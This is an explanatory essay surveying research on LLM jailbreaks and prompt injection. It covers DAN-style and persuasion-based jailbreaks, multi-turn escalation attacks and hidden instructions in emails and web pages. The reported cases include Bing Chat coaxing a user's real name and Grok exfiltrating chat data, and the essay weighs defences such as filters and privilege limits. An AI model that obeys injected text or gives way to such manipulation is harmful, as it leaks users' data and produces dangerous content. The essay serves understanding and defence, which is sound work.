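*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) argues that individual jailbreaks become less effective as companies update their models and filters, but the underlying weakness persists. Recent test results mostly support this, though they depend heavily on the model.

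In *What happens when you test a 2022 DAN prompt on a 2026 model?*, the small research project Failure First assembled 64 attacks in styles that had appeared since 2022, including 17 based on DAN and similar personas. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex complied with none of the attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with almost none. A filter blocked 18 of the attacks on Claude before they reached the model.

In a pilot that tried five DAN-style attacks on smaller models, Meta's Llama 3.2 refused all five, but a very small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with three. These samples are tiny, and language models scored the results. The scoring method mattered a great deal, since a keyword-matching program had put the success rate on GPT-5.2 Codex at 75 percent.

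The project also repeated a version of the Base64 test. Wei and colleagues noted in 2023 that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but that a future GPT-5 might. GPT-5.2 Codex could read ROT13, Base64 and every other encoding in the test, but it still refused the harmful requests. Its safety training now covered these well-known encodings.

Old prompts still work on many models that anyone can download. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, tried 70 known jailbreaks on 15 such models, using 1,239 harmful requests. AIM, by then three years old, was still among the three most effective. The best prompt succeeded about 73 percent of the time on average. But the models complied with 44 percent of the requests without any jailbreak, so much of that success did not depend on the prompt.

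A prompt that works well on average can also work poorly on a particular model. The prompt that did best overall worked only 6 percent of the time on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Software that learned which jailbreaks suited each model succeeded 49 percent of the time on it, so some of the other 69 prompts must have worked better. Shukla and colleagues did little testing on closed models. Developers can update those for every user at once, but they can't change copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

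Leading models can still mishandle role-play even when the old prompts no longer work on them. In May 2026, the research group Telos tested twelve such models from five companies, ten times each, on a harmful role-play in which the user gradually shows signs of real distress. Telos' *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed* reports that only one company's flagship models consistently handled it well. A filter for known jailbreaks would not help, because a distressed user may not be trying to get round a safeguard.

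## Persuading a chatbot with techniques that work on people

People who want a favour are more likely to give a reason, cite an authority or appeal to sympathy than to use role-play. Zeng and colleagues tested these approaches on chatbots and reported in 2024 that, on some leading models, persuasion worked more often than adversarial suffixes.

### Forty techniques from social science

Zeng and colleagues collected 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. They say these fall under 13 broad strategies, although their table lists 15. They class 31 techniques as ethical, including logical appeals, compliments and expert endorsements. They class the other nine, including threats, rumours and misrepresentation, as unethical because of their effects on the person being persuaded.

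A user of the film chatbot that must keep endings secret could simply ask how a film ends. Persuasion techniques add a reason to the same request. A user who relies on misrepresentation might claim to be a subtitler checking the last scene, while one who relies on an emotional appeal might describe an anxious child who can't watch the film without knowing that the dog survives.

Zeng and colleagues called harmful requests reworded in this way "persuasive adversarial prompts". They first asked GPT-4 to write them, but it sometimes changed a request into a harmless one. So they trained GPT-3.5 further on 120 examples, three for each technique, all based on a single harmful request. The resulting model, which they called a "persuasive paraphraser", could also reword requests it had not seen. Three people checked 240 of its prompts and judged that 93 percent used the intended technique correctly.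 At most a tenth told the target model to adopt a persona, and fewer set up an imaginary scene.

The judge model, GPT-4, rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Zeng and colleagues counted only a 5 as a success, so vague or partial answers counted as refusals. Even a score of 5 doesn't prove that an answer would help a criminal, a question Zeng and colleagues leave open.

### Which techniques worked on GPT-3.5

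For their first study, Zeng and colleagues wrote three harmful requests for each of 14 risk categories based on OpenAI's usage policy. The paraphraser produced 20 versions of each request with each of 40 techniques, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests, but each category had some persuasive versions that worked.

Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60 percent in some categories. Threats generally did worse. Requests involving fraud or illegal activity succeeded most often, while those involving hate or harassment were among the least likely to succeed. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because developers have clearer definitions of hateful language to train against.

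The best technique also depended on the subject of the request. Logical appeals worked well on requests for unauthorised legal advice but less well on requests for political campaign material, while appeals to negative emotions did the opposite. Zeng and colleagues concluded that developers could not solve the problem by blocking a few techniques. However, each subject had only three requests, so some of these differences may come from the particular requests rather than the subject.

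### Fifty requests and five models

The second study imitated an attacker who learns from experience. Zeng and colleagues retrained the paraphraser on 230 prompts that had worked in the first study and used it to reword 50 new requests. They tried one technique after another, each in a new conversation, until the judge model gave an answer the top score. A full pass through the 40 techniques counted as one trial.

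They compared persuasion with four existing methods, including the GCG suffix search and PAIR's automated rewriting of prompts. These are the success rates with the three-trial limit for persuasion:

| Method | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompts | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG suffixes | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
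| ARCA | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With up to ten trials, persuasion reached a success rate of 92 percent on Llama 2 and GPT-4 and 94 percent on GPT-3.5. It remained largely ineffective on the Claude models. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of feedback from an AI model during training may explain this, but they did not test it. Role-play sometimes worked on Claude 2, however. When they combined 77 hand-made role-play templates with the 50 requests, it gave a harmful answer in 376 of the 3,850 attempts.

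Zeng and colleagues also suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable, because they understand persuasion better. The evidence for this is thin. After three trials, persuasion had worked on 44 of the 50 requests with GPT-4 and 43 with GPT-3.5. After ten trials, it had worked on 46 with GPT-4 and 47 with GPT-3.5.

### What counts as three trials

Three trials of persuasion could mean 120 different prompts for one request. An attack with that many chances can have a high success rate even if each prompt rarely works. Suppose every prompt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 120 prompts works is then

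1 − (1 − p)¹²⁰

Setting this equal to 0.88, the result for GPT-4, gives p ≈ 0.018, so a success rate of about 1.8 percent per prompt would be enough to produce that result.

The ten-trial result shows that this simple model is wrong. With the same p and 400 prompts, the formula gives each request a 99.9 percent chance of success, but the last 280 prompts worked on only two of the six remaining requests. The requests evidently differed in difficulty. Some failed on hundreds of prompts, while others probably succeeded after a few, in which case the average prompt worked more often than 1.8 percent of the time.

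Repeated prompts may also have slowed progress in the later trials. Zeng and colleagues report that the paraphraser always used its most likely wording, so unless they varied something else, it would have produced the same prompt for the same request and technique in every trial.

A trial meant something different for GCG. Zeng and colleagues built three suffixes using Vicuna and a Llama chat model, and also tried joining them, so a closed model received only a few suffix prompts for each request, compared with up to 120 persuasive ones. The researchers acknowledge that a direct comparison is difficult and point out that a gradient search also takes many steps. But those steps ran on open models and gave the attacker no extra attempts against GPT-4.

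The comparison with PAIR is fairer because Zeng and colleagues let it run 40 conversations of three rounds each, which also makes 120 prompts. Persuasion still had a higher success rate on GPT-4, at 88 percent compared with PAIR's 54 percent. This may be partly because the paraphraser had learned from 230 successful attacks on a closely related model.

### How the suffix figures compare with other tests

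The developers of GCG had reported much higher success rates on some models than Zeng and colleagues obtained with it. On Llama 2, the developers reported 84 percent, while Zeng and colleagues got 16 percent. On GPT-4, the developers reported 46.9 percent, counting an attack as successful if any of four suffixes worked, while Zeng and colleagues got zero. Both groups reported about 86 percent on GPT-3.5.

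Differences in method explain part of the gap. The 84 percent came from a suffix built for Llama 2 alone, while Zeng and colleagues built one suffix for two models. They also counted an attack as successful only if it got the judge's top score, whereas the original team accepted any reasonable attempt to comply. For GPT-4, Zeng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added safety measures after the suffix paper appeared. The version they tested dates from June 2023, a month before that paper, so any added measure was probably a filter around the model rather than new training.

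*HarmBench* (2024) compares attacks more neutrally, testing 18 methods on the same requests and scoring them in the same way. Its version of the persuasion attack is called "PAP-top5", which suggests it used only five of the 40 techniques.

| Test | Llama 2: suffixes | Llama 2: persuasion | GPT-4: suffixes | GPT-4: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 16% | 68% | 0% | 88% |
| HarmBench | 32.5% | 2.7% | 22.0% | 16.8% |

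In this test, suffixes did better than persuasion on both models. Neither did much on GPT-4, which complied with about 21 percent of the requests when asked directly. Averaged over all the models, persuasive prompts succeeded 16.6 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for plain requests. Rewording a request can evidently make an attack less successful, perhaps because the model answers a milder question that the reworded prompt seems to contain.

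The HarmBench result doesn't refute the 88 percent figure, which came from 40 techniques over several trials, while HarmBench used only five. But it means persuasion's lead over suffixes depended on the number of attempts and on the paraphraser. *HarmBench* also found that no attack worked well on every model and that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack.

Zeng and colleagues presented persuasion as a risk from millions of ordinary users, but a language model trained to paraphrase wrote the prompts in their experiments. In their discussion of ethics, they concede that persuasion is hard for most people and that the risk of a widespread attack by users is "relatively low". Better evidence about ordinary users comes from the 2023 fake-news experiment, in which some novices came up with persuasive excuses without instruction.

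### Defences that remove the argument

Many early defences against jailbreaks relied on attacks containing gibberish. Persuasive prompts read like normal text, so Zeng and colleagues did not test perplexity filters, which detect improbable text. They tested seven other defences against the ten-trial version of their attack.

The most effective defence on GPT-4 used another model to reword each prompt before GPT-4 read it, which reduced the attack success rate from 92 to 60 percent. Splitting words into unusual pieces reduced it to 76 percent. Several defences that delete or alter random parts of a prompt and check whether the model's response changes left the rate at 80 percent or more. Changing a few characters may stop a suffix from working but usually leaves an argument intact.

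Zeng and colleagues stress that 60 percent is still higher than the 54 percent PAIR achieved with no defence in place. But the persuasion attack had up to 400 prompts in that test, compared with 120 for PAIR.

They then designed two defences of their own. One added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model that it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. This reduced the success rate to 38 percent on GPT-4 and 12 percent on GPT-3.5, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The other used a model trained to summarise a prompt as its core request. The chatbot saw only that request and usually refused it, which cut the success rate on GPT-4 to 2 percent. But summarising also removed useful details from harmless prompts, and GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 8.97 to 6.65.

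The system prompt against persuasion also cut the success rate of GCG suffixes on GPT-3.5 from 86 percent to zero. Zeng and colleagues took this as a hint that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion, and that a meaningless string might persuade a model in a way people can't understand. A simpler explanation is that a suffix depends on the exact text around it, so any new system prompt might have disrupted it. They could have tested this by adding an unrelated sentence of the same length instead, but they don't report doing so.

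### The Wharton experiments

A persuasive prompt is also longer than a plain request and differs from it in many other ways, so comparing the two leaves a similar doubt. To address this, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and elsewhere paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone but without the persuasion. One of the researchers was Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose seven principles of persuasion they tested.

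In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. To test authority, they claimed that a famous AI developer had said the model would help. In the control, they attributed the claim to a man who knew nothing about AI. Citing the developer instead raised compliance from 32 to 72 percent for the insult and from 5 to 95 percent for the drug.

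Across 28,000 conversations, compliance averaged 33.3 percent with the controls and 72.0 percent with persuasion. The team then ran a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all reason in writing before they answer. They asked each model how to make six regulated substances, chosen because the models neither always refused nor always complied in a pilot. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 percent across 126,000 conversations.

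The table shows compliance with the control prompt, followed by compliance with the persuasive one:

| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9 → 72.4% | 4.7 → 95.2% | 25 → 35% |
| Commitment | 18.8 → 100% | 0.7 → 100% | 47 → 83% |
| Liking | 28.3 → 49.6% | 99.9 → 99.6% | 19 → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2 → 22.5% | 85.4 → 92.3% | 24 → 31% |
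| Scarcity | 13.2 → 85.1% | 47.9 → 77.0% | 54 → 63% |
| Social proof | 90.4 → 95.8% | 1.0 → 17.5% | 57 → 76% |
| Unity | 2.1 → 46.5% | 29.6 → 54.2% | 23 → 45% |

Commitment, also known as the foot-in-the-door technique, had the largest effect in 2026. The user first gets the model to agree to a milder request of the same kind. Without commitment, the average increase that year would have been about 12 points instead of 16. Unity means a shared identity, and in the 2026 example the request came from a sister instead of a stranger.

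All seven lidocaine control prompts made the same request without the persuasion, yet compliance ranged from 0.7 to 99.9 percent. Wording differences unrelated to the principles could therefore matter as much as persuasion did. Each result in the table comes from a particular pair of prompts, and Meincke and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the principles. When they added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell from about 39 to 28 percentage points.

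The direction of the effect is better established than its size. In 2026, all 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, 19 of them statistically significant. Reasoning did not make the models immune, although they sometimes noticed what the user was doing. One wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up".

In the Penn Today article *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, Lennart Meincke said that people can get round protections "with basic persuasion techniques". This held for the models and requests tested, but the models were the companies' smaller ones, and the pilot had excluded substances they always refused to discuss. An earlier pilot with the larger GPT-4o had mixed results, partly because the model already complied with some prompts almost always and with others almost never.

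### Attacks that build up over a conversation

Most of the prompts so far consist of a single message, but people often persuade each other over a whole conversation. An attacker can do the same by starting with harmless questions and moving towards a forbidden one, with each question going only slightly beyond what the chatbot has already discussed. Crescendo, a method from 2024, is the best-known example. A user of the film chatbot might begin with the genre, move to the characters and their plans, and finally ask whether the plan in the last scene works.

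*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites average success rates of 84 to 94 percent for attacks that escalate in this way. An early refusal can make an attack less likely to succeed. In one set of tests it cites, attacks succeeded 54.7 percent of the time overall, but only 6.6 percent when the model had refused the first message. However, the requests that drew an early refusal may have been more blatant.

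Liu and Lin (2025), in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, went further and tried to fit the attack to the model's personality. Their program first asks innocuous questions and uses the answers to score the model from 1 to 5 on five standard personality traits, such as agreeableness. It picks the trait with the score furthest from the midpoint and looks up a matching form of manipulation, such as intimidation by an authority, peer pressure or gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement). A second model then plans the conversation and adjusts the plan after each reply. Liu and Lin report an average success rate of 88.1 percent on models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

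The researchers built the lookup table by instructing GPT-4 to adopt 11 different personas and trying each form of manipulation on every persona. This shows that a persona can change which attack works, as one would expect from role-play prompts, but not that a model without a persona has a stable personality of its own.

In *PsychJail* (August 2026), Feng, Wu and colleagues trained a small language model to choose among Zeng and colleagues' 40 techniques during a conversation. Before each message, the attacking model privately analyses the target's last reply and names the technique it will use next. During training, its reward for getting a harmful answer was divided by the number of messages it had sent, so the reward was five times as large for success on the first message as on the fifth. The attack succeeded 87.3 percent of the time on average against four open models.

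Most of this success came on the first message, which worked for between 63 and 71 percent of the requests, depending on the model. The targets were small models released in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the leading chatbots of 2026.

It is also unclear how much the persuasion techniques contributed. TROJail, a rival method trained over whole conversations without any list of techniques, succeeded 86.2 percent of the time, about one percentage point less than Feng and colleagues' system. Feng and colleagues removed several other parts of their system to measure what each added, but they did not remove the techniques. Their attacking model never used 13 of the 40 techniques.

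Feng and colleagues complain that the "dominant line of work" still treats jailbreaking mainly as prompt optimization. Liu and Lin also object that researchers treat a language model as a static function. Zeng and colleagues made a similar criticism in early 2024. But Feng and colleagues compare their method with six others that hold conversations with the target, so language-based attacks were not rare by 2026. Researchers still tended to use a computer to search for the best attack, as PsychJail does.

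### Do chatbots respond to persuasion as people do?

Researchers who study persuasion agree that chatbots often respond to it but differ on what that implies. Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", meaning they act as if they had human motives, but explicitly deny that the models have human consciousness or experience. Liu and Lin make a stronger claim, that models inherit people's psychological weaknesses from their training text.

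Both accounts rest on learned patterns. In the text that models learn from, people often defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more kindly than strangers. A model trained to predict the next word may learn that agreement tends to follow these cues. Later training may strengthen the habit, because human raters reward polite and cooperative answers. Zeng and colleagues offer a similar explanation and found the word "persuasion" more than 1.5 million times in one widely used collection of training text. None of these teams tested the explanation by changing a model's training data.

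Human-like behavior is therefore compatible with patterns learned from text, since the patterns would cause the behavior. The disagreement is about how closely models resemble people, and whether knowledge of people can predict what a model will do.

Liu and Lin support their view with a formula. They write that an attack succeeds when the model is more likely to comply than refuse, given the persona, the manipulation and the request. This is true of any successful jailbreak, whatever the cause. They also speak of manipulating a model's psychological state, but a conversation does not change the model's weights. It changes only the text the model reads before each reply, so the conversation is a longer input to a fixed function.

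The size of the effects also counts against a close resemblance. Meincke and colleagues note that the effects in their 2025 study were about ten times as large as is typical in social science experiments. People are unlikely to go from almost never helping to almost always helping because of a small change in a neutral sentence. Zeng and colleagues did not try their prompts on people, so nobody knows whether the same arguments would have persuaded a human expert.

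Jordan tested the resemblance more directly, using a technique the Wharton team had left out. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, is turned down, and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 experiment with people, this raised agreement from 16.7 to 50 percent, though later studies usually found a small effect. Zeng and colleagues had included the technique, but only as a single message, with no real refusal.

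Jordan's smaller request was for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which ones deserved some criticism. The larger request was for the model to rank all the institutions of that type, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Nine models each received the smaller request both on its own and after refusing the larger one.

The results went in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3 percent of the time when asked directly and 65.8 percent after refusing the larger request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7 percent to 1.7 percent. Compliance also fell on GPT-5.6 Sol and on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models on which all seven Wharton principles had worked. Jordan concludes that researchers have to establish separately for each family of models whether a human technique works.

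A backlash may still resemble human behavior, since people also become less willing to help if the first request is outrageous. But a general weakness for social pressure, shared by people and models, wouldn't explain why two models reacted so differently to identical words. Companies probably train their models on much of the same public text, so the difference more likely comes from later training. The requests were also for opinions. When Jordan used requests from standard safety tests, mostly for usable material such as instructions or code, none of the six models tested became significantly more compliant.

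Some persuasive prompts may work mainly because a chatbot can't verify what users tell it, which has little to do with psychology. A pharmacist and a poisoner can ask the same question, and to be useful to the pharmacist, a chatbot has to rely on what the user says. If a user lies about being a pharmacist, a model that answers may be applying a sensible rule to false information, as a human adviser who couldn't check the claim might. This could explain much of the success of misrepresentation and appeals to authority.

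A false account of who is asking, or why, can't explain everything in the Wharton results. In the 2026 test of reciprocity, the user provided instructions for making a different substance and claimed either to have copied them out by hand or to have photographed them. Compliance was 31 percent with the handwritten version and 24 percent with the photograph. The difference is small, but the extra effort of copying by hand gives the model no better reason to think the user's purpose is legitimate.

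## Instructions hidden in web pages and emails

A user has to talk to a chatbot to persuade it, but the attacker in a prompt injection may only need to write something that the chatbot will read later. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who puts instructions into the conversation. The operator, the company that built the product, usually isn't involved in the attack either.

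### An email about a street party

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise an email from a neighbour about a street party. At the end of the email, in white text on a white background, the neighbour has written an instruction for AI assistants to end their summaries with a joke about penguins.

The assistant's software first builds a prompt from the operator's system prompt, the user's request and the full text of the email, in that order. The user can't see the white letters, but the model receives them like any others because the software passes on the characters without their colour.

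The software then turns the whole prompt into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. The model has been trained to carry out instructions, and this sequence contains one from the user and another from the neighbour. Labels may mark where the email begins and ends, but they are also text. The model has only a learned tendency to give some parts of the sequence more weight than others. If that tendency fails, the user gets, without knowing why, a summary that ends with a joke about penguins.

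The joke is harmless, but if the assistant can also search the user's mailbox and send messages, the neighbour could have told it to forward something private.

### A name borrowed from databases

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted an example in which he asked GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and print a mocking phrase. GPT-3 printed the phrase, even when Goodside warned it that the text might contain a trick.

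The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the software developer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, which works on careless programs that build a database command by joining their own text to whatever a visitor types. Developers were building GPT-3 prompts the same way, by pasting a user's text after their own instructions.

Databases have a reliable remedy in the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the username separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value to look up. Willison hoped that language models could have one input for instructions and another for data, but did not know whether anyone could build this. One version of GPT-3 already accepted the two separately, but attacks placed in the data still worked. In April 2023, Willison wrote that the remedy looked extremely difficult,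 if not impossible, with the models of the time.

Other quick fixes did no better. Goodside suggested putting the text in quotation marks within a fixed format, but someone soon found a way round it. Several people proposed having a second model check for attacks, but an attacker can include instructions for the second model too. In one example, the text told the checker to report that nothing had happened, and the checker did so. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, had no known solution.

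Twitter users had already attacked a GPT-3 bot that a recruitment startup released on 15 September to reply to posts about remote work. They quickly got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president.

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured the problem that November, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was one of the first papers on the subject, though Willison's post had already linked to another. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and added short attacks they wrote by hand. Their best attack made GPT-3 print a hostile phrase 58.6 percent of the time and a harmless phrase 70 percent of the time. Attacks meant to reveal the application's prompt succeeded up to 23.6 percent of the time.

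The smallest model that Perez and Ribeiro tested printed the hostile phrase only 13.8 percent of the time, and the newest was the most vulnerable. A likely reason is that models that follow instructions better also follow an attacker's instructions better.

### Attackers who never talk to the model

In all these cases, the attacker typed the text into the product. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described an indirect form of the attack, which became possible as companies connected chatbots to search engines and email. An attacker could leave instructions on a web page and wait for a chatbot to retrieve them, or email them to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail.

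The researchers tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in a user's browser. They hid an instruction on one page to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. One of them then posed as a user and asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the user's work, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under their real name. Later it urged the user to click a link that could pass the name on to the attacker. The chatbot came up with its persuasion techniques itself, since the hidden text had not mentioned any.

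Bing Chat normally ended a conversation when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but it accepted such prompts when they came from a web page, evidently because the filter checked only what users typed.

Greshake and colleagues also built mock applications on GPT-4. In one, an email made the assistant send the email's instructions to the user's contacts, so the message could spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. In another, the assistant received a harmless instruction to talk like a pirate, saved it in its long-term notes, and obeyed it again in a later session.

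These demonstrations included no success rates, and one of them, an attack on a tool that suggests code, became much less effective inside larger programs. But they changed the threat model, because the attacker no longer needed any access to the model, even through a chat window.

Greshake and colleagues noted that attacks on machine learning typically involved "powerful algorithms and optimization techniques", while prompt injection took less skill and money. They suggested that researchers might have ignored such attacks. Zeng and colleagues made a similar complaint about jailbreaks almost a year later.

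### Why the database remedy does not carry over

At first, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre also compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases, as ThreatDown reports in *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. In December 2025 the centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which a technical director who signs as David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix.

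A database carries out instructions and stores or looks up data, and a parameterised query works by enforcing this existing difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, since for the model "there is only ever 'next token'". For example, a recruiter might use a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application. The recruiter's request and the candidate's instruction are both earlier text to the model, and they affect its prediction in the same way.

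Developers can still train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions, or put tags around outside text. David C recommends these measures because they make attacks harder, and cites Microsoft research on marking external text. They teach the model to tell the two apart, but don't guarantee that it will. Blocking known phrases is even less useful, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

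David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its privileges. For example, a backup program that has permission to open every file on a computer might fetch a private file for a user who isn't allowed to read it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed, and should not use a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

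SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites but before most developers had protected them. David C fears that companies are now similarly adding language models to their products before protecting them.

### Treating the agent like an employee

In December 2025, OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025). In security, social engineering means tricking people into giving away information or access.

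OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) attributes the choice of analogy to a change in the attacks. Early attackers could simply edit a Wikipedia article to include an instruction for AI agents. As models became less likely to obey bare commands, attackers began to add reasons and context.

OpenAI gives the example of an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It read like a routine follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and listed several ordinary office tasks. The list included a request to send an employee's name and address to an outside system, and the email said the assistant had full authority to do so. In tests where the user asked the assistant to research the day's emails about hiring, the attack worked half the time. That request closely matched the email's subject, so the rate might be lower for other requests.

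Many companies sell filters placed between an agent and the outside world to block malicious text. According to OpenAI, these filters usually miss well-developed attacks of this kind. To recognise the restructuring email as an attack, a filter would need information about whether the meeting took place and who had authorised what. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

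OpenAI recommends treating an AI agent like a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer trains them to spot false claims but expects some to succeed anyway, so a separate system limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls they would place on a person in the same job.

The Decoder, a news site about AI, called the comparison misleading, and people and models do differ in an important way. A clerk who pays a false invoice has believed a lie, but still knows that the invoice came from outside the company. The assistant in the street party example only had to treat the neighbour's sentence as if the user had written it, without believing anything false.

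The comparison also affects what people expect of future models. OpenAI thinks a sufficiently intelligent model will resist social engineering better than a person. If these attacks work because models have no boundary between instructions and data, as David C argues, there is less reason to expect intelligence alone to stop them.

Despite this disagreement, David C and OpenAI both recommend designing products to limit what a deceived agent can do. David C started from the privileges of ordinary software and OpenAI from the management of employees, but their advice doesn't depend on whether a language model resembles a person.

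### Filters and limits

If attackers make n attempts, each with a chance p of success, and each success costs the victim d, the expected loss is

n × p × d

The comparison with code injection leads developers to reduce p by separating data from instructions or filtering out attacks. The comparisons with social engineering and confused deputies lead them to reduce d.

Suppose a shop's AI agent receives 1,000 fraudulent requests for a $500 refund and grants 5 percent of them. The shop loses $25,000. A filter that cuts the success rate to 1 percent reduces the loss to $5,000. A $20 limit on each refund reduces it to $1,000 without any filter. If attackers then find a wording that works every time, the loss rises to $500,000 with the filter alone and to $20,000 with the limit alone.

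Research on defences has concentrated on keeping attacks from succeeding. *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025), a survey of attacks on language models, sorts defences into those that prevent attacks and those that detect them. It has no category for defences that limit the damage from a successful attack.

David C repeats a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to the user's private files until it had finished. This makes the assistant less useful, because the user may want it to reply to the stranger with details from one of those files.

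OpenAI uses a narrower limit called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says that in most cases it knows of, the model refuses the attacker's instruction before this check is needed, but the company doesn't report how often the check succeeds.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agents with an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0 percent of the attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6 percent with older safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The company said that "no browser agent is immune" and that even a rate of about 1 percent was a meaningful risk.

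Its results for a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5, were better. Anthropic reports that the model improved more at resisting prompt injection than on any of its other safety tests for agents. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on the browser agent succeeded 3.7 percent of the time without extra protection and never with it, across 129 scenarios. The protection has two layers, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder gives no figure for either layer alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

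Zero failures in 129 scenarios would still be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent, if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 percent against the previous version.

Unlike a refund limit, the second layer requires a judgement about each action. Anthropic's guidance for users of its browser extension describes an automated check that can see the latest screenshot and stops anything that looks unsafe. An attacker might be able to influence that judgement through what is on the screen. David C recommended fixed rules that don't rely on a language model, so an attacker's wording can't change them.

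### Grok and Gemini in August 2026

An attack from August 2026 shows the difference between a filter and a fixed limit more clearly than these tests. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, found a way to steal users' data from xAI's chatbot Grok. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes the general method, in which the attacker puts encrypted instructions on a web page. When a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypts the instructions and follows them, sending personal data from the user's chats to the attacker.

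Researchers believe the filters missed the instructions because they scanned the page before Grok had decrypted anything. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2023 about filters that are less capable than the model they protect. The attack doesn't fit the trend OpenAI described, since it relied on encryption rather than a believable story.

The same disguise worked on Gemini, Google's chatbot, but Adversa couldn't use it to steal data. Utevsky told The Register (*Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*) that Gemini doesn't let the programs it runs connect to outside websites, so they couldn't send the data out. Adversa could use the disguise only to jailbreak Gemini, that is, to get forbidden answers from it, including instructions for an incendiary weapon.

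The filters therefore failed on both chatbots. Gemini's lack of a connection to outside websites protected its users' data but didn't stop the harmful answers. This is only one comparison, between products that differ in many other ways, and Google may have left out the connection for unrelated reasons.

Utevsky told xAI about the problem on 3 June. According to The Register, the company acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. The attack still worked on 20 August, when Ars Technica published *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). Earlier that week, other researchers had got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, to reveal a password from a user's inbox. Ars Technica suggested that the companies were limiting the harm from such attacks instead of fixing the underlying cause.

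### Malware and court filings

Researchers carried out the attacks on Grok and Copilot, but criminals also write text for AI systems to read. Security companies now use language models to help sort and explain suspicious files, so some malware authors put messages to those models in their files. TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way* reports an early case in which the hidden text was meant to make an AI detector classify the file as harmless, but failed.

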